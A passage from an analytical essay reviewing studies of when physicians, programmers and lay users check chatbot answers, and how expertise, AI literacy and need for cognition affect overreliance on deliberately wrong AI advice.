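Xu's explanation is that an expert can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while a less experienced user may treat that reasoning as part of the evidence. If he is right, the physicians were checking from memory, as Ruth does. But the experiments recorded only diagnoses and deference, so the results would look the same whether a physician ignored the AI or examined its reasoning and rejected it.

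Following the AI isn't necessarily a bad choice for a novice. If both lay figures are changes from the same baseline, the explanations help lay people overall whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 / 34). *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, which tested 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements, found the largest gains among those who did worst without AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so these ratings didn't show whether the AI had helped.

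The physicians were also more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, and the language model's explanations had a particularly strong effect when they came first. People usually ask a chatbot a question before they have worked out an answer, and experts who do so may lose some of their advantage.

Physicians can be misled by AI even when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the group with the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants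 in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors don't seem to have deterred many physicians from using it. The trial shows that expertise doesn't make people immune to AI errors, but it doesn't show how much expertise protects them, because all participants were physicians.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning would help. Its 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and in three of them the AI's recommendation contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a score and a traffic light for each case, both derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

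The physicians may already have known enough to catch some of the errors but seen too little reason to look for them. On this reading, expertise had given them a high d, and the traffic light raised p for the right cases. However, a physician could also have seen a red light and rejected the recommendation without examining it. The reasoning scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and the trial did not report how often anyone checked.

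### Physicians who had to check

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that required 46 physicians working in dermatology to check an AI system's answers. Twenty of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the AI's answer along with passages from textbooks and guidelines. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could keep or change their own.

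With the AI's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought none of the passages supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

In those other 15 cases, a physician who knew the right answer read the source, decided it supported a wrong answer, and changed their mind. The same thing happened with the traction question, but these physicians were specialists reading specialist texts. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians didn't reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't establish that the answer was correct. The value of d for this kind of check was evidently well below 1.

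The numbers are small, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53% for the 8 of 23. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's. In that case, their doubt would explain the change, not the passage. The researchers also removed some of what an expert would normally use. They withheld the names of the guidelines and textbooks, highlighted the relevant sentences in advance, and told participants not to consult anything else.

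Restrictions like the last one make it hard to learn how expertise affects checking. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared 42 intermediate and senior physicians before and after they had help from a language model. The benefit didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although the study was probably too small to find a difference. It also barred participants from using textbooks, guidelines and websites between the two rounds. Such a rule makes it easier to attribute a change to the AI, but it means the experiment can't show whether senior physicians normally look up more or less than their colleagues.

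### Programmers and researchers

Users can check a model's code by running it, a test that most medical questions don't allow. Beginners can do this as easily as experts, which should narrow the gap in c, but a gap in d remains because some errors don't show up when the code runs. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes developers' complaints about AI output that looks plausible, compiles and still wastes their time. A user has to be able to read such code to find what is wrong with it.

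The programming site Stack Overflow ran a survey in mid-2025 that drew 49,009 responses. *Stack Overflow Survey 2025*, a summary of the results, reports that 3% of all developers "highly trust" the output of AI tools, compared with 2.6% of experienced developers. Figures like these are weak evidence that experts are more careful, though people sometimes cite them for that purpose. The gap is about four developers in every 1,000, and the question was about trust, which doesn't show whether developers check the output. A developer with little trust in AI code may test every line of it or may write their own instead.

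A smaller Stack Overflow survey comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it asked which sources developers use when they learn. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that experienced developers still go to technical documentation first, while those earlier in their careers may start with AI. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, and 58% used both AI and documentation.

A developer who reads the documentation before asking an AI has something to compare the answer with later, though the reading isn't itself a check on that answer. Similarly, the clinicians who made up their own minds first were harder to mislead. A novice who asks the AI first and then opens the documentation may be the more active checker, but they would read it with the AI's answer already in mind.

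In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all of the domain experts evaluating a question-answering system for scholarly papers compared its output with the papers themselves. One looked at whether the information came from the main text or a figure, and whether the system had pointed to the right sections. Few novices would think to check these things. But the researchers had asked the experts to evaluate the system, so their thoroughness is weak evidence of what they do in their ordinary work.

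### Feeling familiar with a subject

Many studies measure how well people know a subject by self-rating instead of testing. People decide whether to check a model's answer based on what they think they know, but whether they catch an error depends on what they actually know.

Suppose Daniel reads a few articles about tax and now believes he would notice 70% of errors, as Ruth would, when he would actually notice 10%. He reads the chatbot's answer about the laptop, sees nothing wrong and decides that a four-minute lookup isn't worth the trouble. He now accepts nine wrong answers in every 100, up from five when he felt ignorant and followed the link.

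Feeling familiar with a topic and having tested expertise in it can have opposite effects on errors, even if both lead people to look things up less often. Some evidence suggests that people who feel familiar with a topic are more likely to accept wrong answers about it.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) measured domain knowledge by asking people whether they were responsible for their utility bills and how well they understood energy use at home. These questions are closer to a measure of how familiar people felt with the subject. They measured AI literacy by asking how often and how long people had used AI tools and how skilled they thought they were with them. Splitting the 85 participants at the median on both measures gave four groups of 12 to 28 people.

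Participants played a homeowner who wanted to lower their energy bill. The researchers uploaded the home's energy data to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and gave participants unlimited time to find the five best changes. They had expected people with more domain knowledge to hold longer conversations to validate ChatGPT's suggestions.

Jung and colleagues found no significant differences among their four groups in conversation length or in how far participants evaluated ChatGPT's suggestions. Conversations averaged 13.2 and 12.9 turns in the two groups with little domain knowledge, and 13.4 and 10.9 in the two with more. Evaluation, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41 and 0.47 in the groups with little knowledge, and 0.39 and 0.40 in those with more.

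These scores are a poor measure of verification, though. A language model assigned them, and a remark such as "I think the oven idea makes sense" counted as evaluating a suggestion. Participants could question ChatGPT's suggestions or compare them with what they knew about houses, but they had no direct access to the energy data and no other tool for testing its calculations. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether knowledgeable people check more.

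In the paper's example of a good conversation, a participant who rated high on both domain knowledge and AI literacy rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator as impractical and asked whether running the pool pump less would affect the water. This participant ended up with all of the solutions the researchers had worked out beforehand. Another, with little domain knowledge but high AI literacy, asked a series of follow-up questions without doubting the first answer, and matched 20% of the solutions. But a third, who rated low on both, matched 80% in only four turns. The group averages are better evidence than these hand-picked cases, and they don't show that people with more domain knowledge did better.

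The four groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, which was how many of the five target appliances people identified. Self-rated domain knowledge didn't predict this (p = 0.446), but AI literacy did (p = 0.009). The groups with high AI literacy identified 77% and 76% of the appliances, and those with low AI literacy identified 69% and 63%. One passage in the paper reverses this relationship, but the paper's conclusion matches the group averages. With 24 measures, one significant result could easily be chance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

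Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may reduce the differences between people with more and less expertise, but their data can't establish this. A lack of significant differences among small groups isn't evidence that the groups are the same, and participants rated their own expertise, which the experiment never tested. Jung and colleagues defend the self-ratings by arguing that people's beliefs about their own knowledge shape how they approach an AI. This is a fair argument for a study of whether people decide to check, but a weaker one for a study of how well they do on the task.

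Participants also rated their understanding of home energy use higher after the session than before. In the group with little domain knowledge and high AI literacy, 91.7% agreed that the conversation had improved their knowledge. Some of them had probably learned something, but the study didn't test their knowledge, and the person who accepted ChatGPT's poor first answer was in this group. If talking to a chatbot increases people's confidence in their knowledge more than their actual knowledge, they will be more inclined to judge the next answer from memory.

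## AI literacy

Daniel can understand that a chatbot may invent a realistic tax rule even if he knows no tax law. Someone who understands this should estimate a higher chance of error, p, than someone who takes fluent writing as a sign of knowledge, and should therefore check more. They may also choose better checks (a higher d), because they know that asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" can produce another invention.

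People who know a lot about AI, or think they do, may instead be the most at ease with it. They may use it all day, see it get most things right, and trust themselves to notice when it doesn't. Literacy would then lower p and make people too sure of their own checks. The risk is greater with self-rated literacy, because people who overrate their knowledge of AI probably also overrate their ability to spot its mistakes.

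### Knowing which answers to doubt

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two sources of scepticism. A user may notice something odd in an answer, such as a contradiction, or may know that models often get that kind of content wrong, as with numbers, citations and medical guidance. AI literacy should help most with the second, because a smooth, consistent answer gives the user nothing odd to notice.

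Suppose Amir, Beth and Clara each ask a chatbot ten questions for an essay: five for explanations of textbook ideas and five for references. The chatbot gets 2% of the explanations and 30% of the references wrong. Checking an answer takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors, and each missed error wastes 20 minutes. If p is the probability that an answer is wrong, checking it saves time on average when p is above 3 / (0.9 × 20), or about 16.7%.

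Amir knows roughly how often the chatbot is wrong overall. He puts the probability of an error (p) at 16% for every answer, so he checks nothing. Beth has read a general warning, puts p at 20% for every answer and checks them all. Clara knows that chatbots often invent references, so she checks only the references.

| User | Answers checked | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
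|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Beth | 10 | 30 | 3.2 | 33.2 |
| Clara | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Clara knows the most about AI and loses the least time, but Beth would look the most careful in a study that counted checks. Beth's checking saves her no time compared with Amir, although she hands in a more accurate essay than Amir or Clara. Literacy like Clara's can therefore raise or lower the number of checks, depending on whom she is compared with.

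It is still unclear whether real users behave like Clara. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content to see whether people check riskier kinds more closely.

### How studies measure AI literacy

Some researchers measure AI literacy with a knowledge test. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used 25 multiple-choice questions on where companies and websites use AI, how AI works, good practice and regulation. Some of their studies used a different test, with 17 questions that they had chatbots draft from a published list of AI competencies.

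Other researchers ask people how familiar they are with AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on health questions that included one such item, with answers from "not familiar at all" to "extremely familiar".

Skill scales are longer but also rely on how people rate themselves. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) used SNAIL, a 31-item scale covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) gave graduate students the Meta AI Literacy Scale, which has nine dimensions and a total score. Only three items in that study measured what students could do without the AI rather than how they rated themselves, and all three were about course content.

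A questionnaire can also mix literacy with other traits. Jung and colleagues' home energy study included past use of AI in its questionnaire, so the high-literacy groups were partly groups of experienced users.

Knowledge tests avoid self-flattery, but their questions can overlap with the behaviour or attitude under study. Zhou and colleagues kept their test short by taking two questions from an established one. The first was about what a language model does, and the right answer was that it predicts the next word from the words before it. The second was about how to treat a language model's answers when gathering material for an assignment, and the right answer was that they aren't necessarily more trustworthy than internet sources and that you should cross-check them.

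If a study found that people who score high on this test check more, part of the reason would be that the test covers whether people should check. The second question also penalises trust, because one of the wrong options recommends verifying a chatbot's answers but calls them generally more trustworthy than internet sources. A person who checks everything can lose the point by agreeing with that comparison.

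### Who is keen to use AI

Tully and colleagues surveyed 301 people online, and 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

In most tests across seven studies comparing countries, students and online samples, people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or have it do a task.

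It is tempting to conclude that people who know little about AI use it without checking, but receptivity doesn't measure checking. The study of 234 undergraduates shows the difference most clearly. After taking the 25-question test, students said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on this scale:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Would not use it |
| 2 | Would use it for ideas and write the assignment themselves |
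| 3 | Would have it write a first draft and rewrite that |
| 4 | Would have it write the assignment and fact-check the result |
| 5 | Would have it write the assignment and submit the text as written |

Each additional right answer on the test predicted an average score 0.05 points lower, so two students seven right answers apart would differ by about a third of a point. A lower score can mean less use, more checking or both. For example, a class would average 3 if half the students avoided the chatbot and the other half submitted its text unread. A class in which everyone fact-checked the text would average 4 and so count as more receptive, even though nobody submitted unchecked work.

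The researchers also tested whether students would use the chatbot at all. Each additional right answer lowered the odds of using it by about 12%, so at least part of the link comes from high-scoring students avoiding the tool. The researchers did not compare students who would fact-check the text with those who would submit it as written in either analysis. That comparison would come closest to measuring checking, and the data are public. However, students' stated plans for imaginary assignments may differ from what they do.

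Tully and colleagues attribute their result to a sense that AI is magical. In a sample of 1,006 US adults, people with lower AI literacy scores agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this agreement statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity. Someone who thinks a chatbot is magical might well see no need to check what it says.

However, another of the studies, with 1,000 participants, found that people with lower AI literacy scores thought AI was less capable. If this carries over to chatbot answers, literate people would have a lower p, contrary to the case for literacy. It may not, because participants rated AI on tasks such as composing a song and piloting a plane, and a person can be impressed by what AI can do and still know that it invents references.

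The type of task matters too. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for each of ten tasks. Half of them saw tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and those with lower literacy scores were again keener on AI. The other half saw tasks that depend more on logic or computation, such as fact-checking and verifying sources for a news outlet, and people with higher scores were keener on AI for these. Looking up a fact is more like these tasks than like writing an opinion piece, so literate users might be willing to leave factual questions to a chatbot.

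The evidence about chatbots in particular is also weaker than the headline result. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed a study by Tully and colleagues in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. Only one kind was writing assistants such as ChatGPT. The other four were image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps, which 65% to 78% of people had never used, depending on the kind.

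For those four kinds, one standard deviation more AI literacy went with odds of having used the tool that were about a third lower. For writing assistants, the result depended on what else the analysis held constant:

| Factors held constant | Odds ratio for more frequent use of writing assistants | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, gender, general knowledge, desire for autonomy | 0.91 | 0.387 |
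| Readiness to adopt technology, gender, general knowledge, desire for autonomy | 0.75 | 0.010 |

The odds ratios were calculated from the published coefficients. Readiness to adopt technology probably explains much of the difference. People with high test scores tend to be readier to adopt new technology, and readier people use AI more, which partly hides a tendency among literate people to use it less. Both analyses are defensible, so the study doesn't settle whether people who know less about AI use chatbots more. Inouzhe Valdes chose to separate the tools after the original results were out, so the reanalysis deserves less weight than a planned test.

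### Who misjudges their own results

The best evidence for the counter-view comes from the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. In it, 246 people in the US solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT shown beside each problem. Participants had to prompt it at least once per problem and could then chat as long as they liked. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

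On average they got 13.0 answers right but thought they had got 16.5 right, so they expected about 17.5% of their answers to be wrong when 35% were. A person who uses such an estimate to decide what to check will assume half the true error rate and skip many worthwhile checks.

People who scored higher on the SNAIL scale of AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This held for technical knowledge and, more surprisingly, for critical appraisal of AI, the part of literacy that seems most likely to protect people. According to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's article *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, co-author Robin Welsch thinks AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

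A more mundane explanation is that some people rate themselves generously on everything. They would report high AI literacy, high confidence and a high score, so literacy and confidence would be correlated even if knowledge of AI had no effect. The order of the questions makes this worse, because participants filled in the SNAIL scale after the problems, when those who believed they had done well had a new reason to think they were good with AI. A knowledge test before the first problem would have separated what people knew from how highly they thought of themselves.

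The result is also about how people judged their finished answers, not whether they checked what ChatGPT told them. Someone may work through a problem carefully, compare their reasoning with ChatGPT's and still be too confident in their answer. The experiment is a good reason not to treat self-rated AI literacy as a sign of careful use, but it doesn't show that people who know more about AI check less.

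### Warnings about health answers

Zhou and colleagues used both a knowledge test and a self-rating, and the two gave different results. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 500 US adults to one of five conditions. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it and showed a health conversation in which the AI's reply was inappropriate. Some read about general risks and others about risks specific to health, and about half also got cards on how language models work.

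Everyone then watched the same five scripted conversations, on topics from a blood test result to loneliness. Afterwards they rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted language models for health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use them for it.

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks did. Average confidence in deciding when to rely on a model did not change significantly (3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them).

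The results behind these averages differed by AI literacy. Among people who did not read the cards, those with the lowest scores on the two-question test trusted language models the most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. Some of the link between low scores and trust must come from the test itself, because people lose a point if they consider a model more trustworthy than the internet. The evidence for the cards' effect is stronger, because people were randomly assigned to read them.

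Zhou and colleagues report that with each additional right answer, the effect of the cards changed by 0.31 points for trust and 0.42 for confidence. Combined with the averages, these coefficients give a rough estimate of the effect at each score.

| Right answers on the test | Change in trust | Change in confidence about when to rely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

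People who knew least lost the most trust, which brought them closer to those who knew more. Their confidence in deciding when to rely on a model also appears to have fallen, while confidence rose among people who answered both questions correctly. The paper's introduction reports that low scorers' confidence was no different with the cards, but its results section reports that it moved towards that of high scorers. The coefficients fit the results section, but they don't establish that the change at any single score differs from zero.

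The fall in confidence may be a good outcome, because people who got no answers right had been the most confident in their judgement despite having the least basis for it. The rise among high scorers shows only that they felt better able to decide, since the experiment didn't test whether anyone's decisions were sound.

Neither self-rated familiarity with language models nor how often people used them made a significant difference to either effect. A researcher who had only asked participants how familiar they were would have concluded that literacy didn't matter. But these analyses were exploratory, and the paper reports ten. After a strict correction for ten tests, the result for confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but the result for trust (p = 0.033) would not. A two-question test is also a crude measure, because lucky guesses can move someone from the bottom to the middle.

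The experiment didn't record whether people checked anything, so the closest evidence is what they wrote after reading the cards. Many concluded that they should be cautious and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. In terms of the rule, the cards seem to have raised p but not changed d much. One participant had thought some of the example replies were fine until the card pointed out what was wrong with them, which suggests that a person can accept the warning and still miss the next error.

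### What happens when people learn more about AI

The links described so far between literacy and other traits are all correlations. Tully and colleagues measured literacy in every study without trying to change it, which they considered hard to do meaningfully in a short time. To find out whether greater literacy makes people check more, researchers have to teach some people about AI, leave others untaught and compare how much each group checks.

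The cards on how language models work are a small test of this kind. They explained, for instance, that a model generates text by probability and that its claims are hard to trace to a source. Zhou and colleagues expected these explanations to lower trust and make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Trust was slightly lower with the explanations than with risk cards alone, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071), and confidence was unchanged. They tested people's knowledge only before showing the cards, so it is unclear how much people learned from them.

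Longer AI literacy lessons may do more than short ones. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Regulating use is broader than checking answers, since it can include deciding when to ask and how to word the question. The paper cites a 2025 trial, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, which measured whether people accepted wrong answers and found no improvement.

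These results are compatible, because students can learn to ask better questions and still fail to recognise a wrong answer. Tutorials on older machine-learning systems also have a mixed record. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chiang and Yin as evidence that these tutorials can reduce overreliance, but note that the effects of such interventions vary between tasks and users.

General reminders have had little effect. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to how they took its diagnostic advice. In another study, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

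More specific information has worked better. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review also covers, people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, they got better at detecting its errors and at relying on it when they should. Clara has this sort of knowledge about references. But the descriptions covered one system doing one task, and people could consult them while they worked. A course on AI literacy has to prepare students for a chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject and whose weak points may have changed by the time they use it.

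## Need for cognition and reflective thinking

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, might predict who checks a chatbot's answers, even among users who know equally well where chatbots go wrong. Someone who knows that chatbots invent references still has to look each one up, and some people mind that work much more than others do.

On this view, checking is mostly mental effort. A fluent answer is easy to accept, but to doubt it a reader has to keep it in mind, look for a flaw and perhaps work the problem out again. Suppose a check would take eight minutes and save six on average. Omar finds close reading a chore, so he weighs all eight minutes against the six and accepts the answer. Lena enjoys close reading, and eight minutes of it bother her no more than four minutes of housework would, so she checks. Because need for cognition is stable and applies to any subject, it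 could explain why the same people keep checking whatever they ask about. The survey of knowledge workers fits this, since people who tended more to reflect on their work were more likely to report critical thinking.

Someone might enjoy thinking so much that they seldom ask a chatbot anything, which leaves them few answers to check. If Lena is such a person, she might ask four questions a week and check two of the answers, while Omar asks 20 and checks five. She checks half of her answers and he checks a quarter of his, but a study that counted checks would rank Omar as more careful.

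People who enjoy hard problems can still find it boring to look up sources. Such a person may test an answer only by reasoning about it, which will expose a faulty calculation but not an invented court case. Checking also need not take much thought. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, argue that practice can make checking routine and that search engines and AI tools can do part of the work. Enjoying mental effort should make less difference among people who have such a routine.

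### Enjoying thought and being good at it

On the need-for-cognition questionnaire, people rate themselves on statements such as (paraphrased) getting satisfaction from thinking hard for hours. None of the statements mentions AI or checking, so a link between this scale and checking can't come from overlapping questions, as it could with the AI literacy test that included a question on whether people should cross-check answers. But some people may score higher because they like to see themselves as thinkers.

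Three other characteristics often appear alongside need for cognition. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which researchers measure with a timed test. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind, which they usually measure with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a patch of weeds doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 20, and people have to say when it covered half the pond. Many think of day 10, but the answer is day 19. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinion and to change one's mind.

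A person may enjoy thinking without being good at it, or be good at it but dislike the effort. In the rule, enjoying thinking lowers c, while being good at it raises d and probably lowers c as well. Open-mindedness matters most after a check, because it affects what people do when they find that they or the chatbot may be wrong.

An experiment from before ChatGPT suggests that people who enjoy thinking benefit more from being pushed to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people help from a simulated AI and tested designs meant to force them to think, such as making them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. On average, they helped people with a higher need for cognition more. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance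 most. The experiment measured whether people accepted wrong advice, so it doesn't show how they examined it.

### Puzzles with an assistant that was sometimes wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint, reports the largest set of results on this trait and chatbots, from three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants typed answers to seven cognitive reflection puzzles, reworded to be less familiar. Most could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked.

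Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It sounded confident and gave a short explanation either way. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 238 of whom had the assistant. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, and followed its wrong advice in 79.8% of those cases. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with the assistant were also more confident overall than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

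After the puzzles, participants answered questions about their need for cognition and their trust in AI, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. The table gives the odds ratio for each additional standard deviation.

| Trait | Consulting the assistant | Following its wrong advice after consulting it | Solving the puzzle when it was set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |
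| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |

Need for cognition and fluid intelligence were associated with nearly the same gain in accuracy when the assistant was wrong, but the behaviour behind the gain differed. People with a higher need for cognition, who enjoy thinking more, were less likely to consult the assistant (about 42% instead of 53%, an odds ratio of 0.65). Once they had consulted it, they were not clearly harder to mislead. People with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow wrong advice after consulting the assistant (about 48% instead of 80%, an odds ratio of 0.23).

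Study 1 found no significant link between need for cognition and following wrong advice, but it was too small to show whether one exists. The 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio of 0.74 runs from 0.36 to 1.51, so need for cognition might have cut the odds by nearly two thirds or raised them by half.

Consulting the assistant less often also can't account for the whole gain in accuracy. Suppose people who didn't consult it did as well as the group that never had it, solving 45.8% of the puzzles. People who did consult it must then have solved about 19% to bring the overall figure down to 31.5%. If someone consults it on 42% of puzzles instead of 53%, and nothing else changes, their accuracy rises from 31.5% to about 34%. The odds ratio of 1.86 implies a rise to about 46%. The statistical model may account for some of the gap between 34% and 46%, but most of it probably has another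 source, likely that people who enjoy thinking are better at solving such puzzles by themselves.

In Study 1, then, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the assistant less often and may have done better without it. This seems to have protected them before they received any answer, which is useful but different from checking the answers.

Scrutiny is hard to detect in this experiment. The software recorded whether people opened the chat and their final answer, so a participant who asked the assistant, worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake would look the same as one who copied the answer. The researchers did not measure outside lookups, and they told online participants in their studies not to use other aids.

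The order of the tasks causes a difficulty like the one in the experiment with law school admission problems. Participants described themselves after the puzzles, and someone who had just let a chatbot do most of the work might be less inclined to say they love hard thinking.

### What changes when the studies are combined

Study 2 had 485 participants, and 228 of them had to answer each puzzle within 30 seconds. Need for cognition did not significantly predict how much people used the assistant (p = 0.10) or whether they followed its advice (odds ratio 0.84, p = 0.16). However, the result for following advice combines right and wrong advice. Someone who examines each answer should follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, so scrutiny could leave the overall rate nearly unchanged.

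Another comparison in Study 2 gives some evidence that people who enjoy thinking ask the assistant less, which agrees with Study 1. People who used the assistant at least twice had an average need-for-cognition score of 3.36, against 3.57 for the others. This evidence is far weaker than the reported p-value of less than one in a billion suggests. The test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 people, which implies that the data included each person several times, once for each puzzle. Counting everyone once would cut the test statistic from about 6.2 to about 2.5.

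The combined analysis covers all three studies and a small online replication of Study 1, and it is the main reason to revise that study's conclusion. Shaw and Nave found that when people consulted the assistant on a puzzle and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave a wrong answer of their own 7.1% of the time.

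Each additional standard deviation in need for cognition multiplied the odds of adopting the wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, by 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.64). If those are the only two outcomes, adoption falls from about 79% of cases to 63%. With more data, then, people who enjoyed thinking were better at resisting wrong answers they had asked for. This is consistent with Study 1, because 0.46 lies well within Study 1's wide confidence interval.

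The combined result does not show that people with a higher need for cognition examined the answers more closely. It compares adopting the wrong answer with solving the puzzle, so people who rejected the answer but then made their own mistake don't count as having resisted. Being good at puzzles therefore contributes to this result, as does being suspicious or careful. The corresponding odds ratio for fluid intelligence was 0.37, a somewhat stronger association than for need for cognition.

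People may also have asked at different points. Suppose Lena asks only after working out a tentative answer, which she can compare with the assistant's, while Omar asks as soon as he has read the puzzle and has nothing to compare. Lena would then resist more wrong answers, even if both gave the reply the same few seconds of attention. We can't tell from the final answers how often this happened.

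Shaw and Nave also used a broader measure, which showed a smaller effect. They tested how much people's accuracy depended on whether the assistant was right, whether or not they had consulted it. Each standard deviation increase in need for cognition multiplied this dependence by 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), compared with 0.69 for fluid intelligence and 2.81 for trust in AI. A smaller study could easily miss the effect of need for cognition.

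Cognitive reflection can't be isolated in the same way, because the puzzles are the standard test of it. A person who tends to question a first answer should do better on them with or without an assistant. To find out whether it predicts resistance to a chatbot's wrong advice, researchers would have to measure it on one set of problems and give the advice on another.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own business school, says that people who both enjoy thinking and reason well are more likely to notice that something is off and to push back. The combined analysis supports the claim about pushing back, but the claim about noticing is an inference from that result. Study 1 is also a reason to treat the two traits separately, since only reasoning ability was clearly associated with rejecting wrong advice in that study.

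### Paying people to think

Study 3 tested whether people would resist wrong advice more often if they had a reason to, whatever their personality. Its 450 participants solved the puzzles online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected the assistant's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't simply become suspicious of all its advice.

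In the combined analysis, payment and feedback reduced the odds that people would adopt a wrong answer rather than reject it and solve the puzzle (odds ratio 0.38, confidence interval 0.15 to 0.93). A difference of about one and a quarter standard deviations in need for cognition would have the same effect. The comparison is rough because the confidence interval is wide, but it suggests that many people who do little thinking in an unpaid puzzle study can do more when it matters to them.

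Under the rule, this happens for two reasons. Payment raises L, the loss from a missed error, and feedback raises p by showing people that the assistant makes mistakes. Neither makes thinking more enjoyable. The researchers introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which had the larger effect. When more is at stake, as on a tax return, how much someone enjoys thinking may matter less.

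Even with payment and feedback, people accepted most of the wrong advice they asked for. Time pressure had the opposite effect of payment and feedback, multiplying the odds of adopting a wrong answer by about 3.2 in the combined analysis.

### Assistants that argue for the wrong answer

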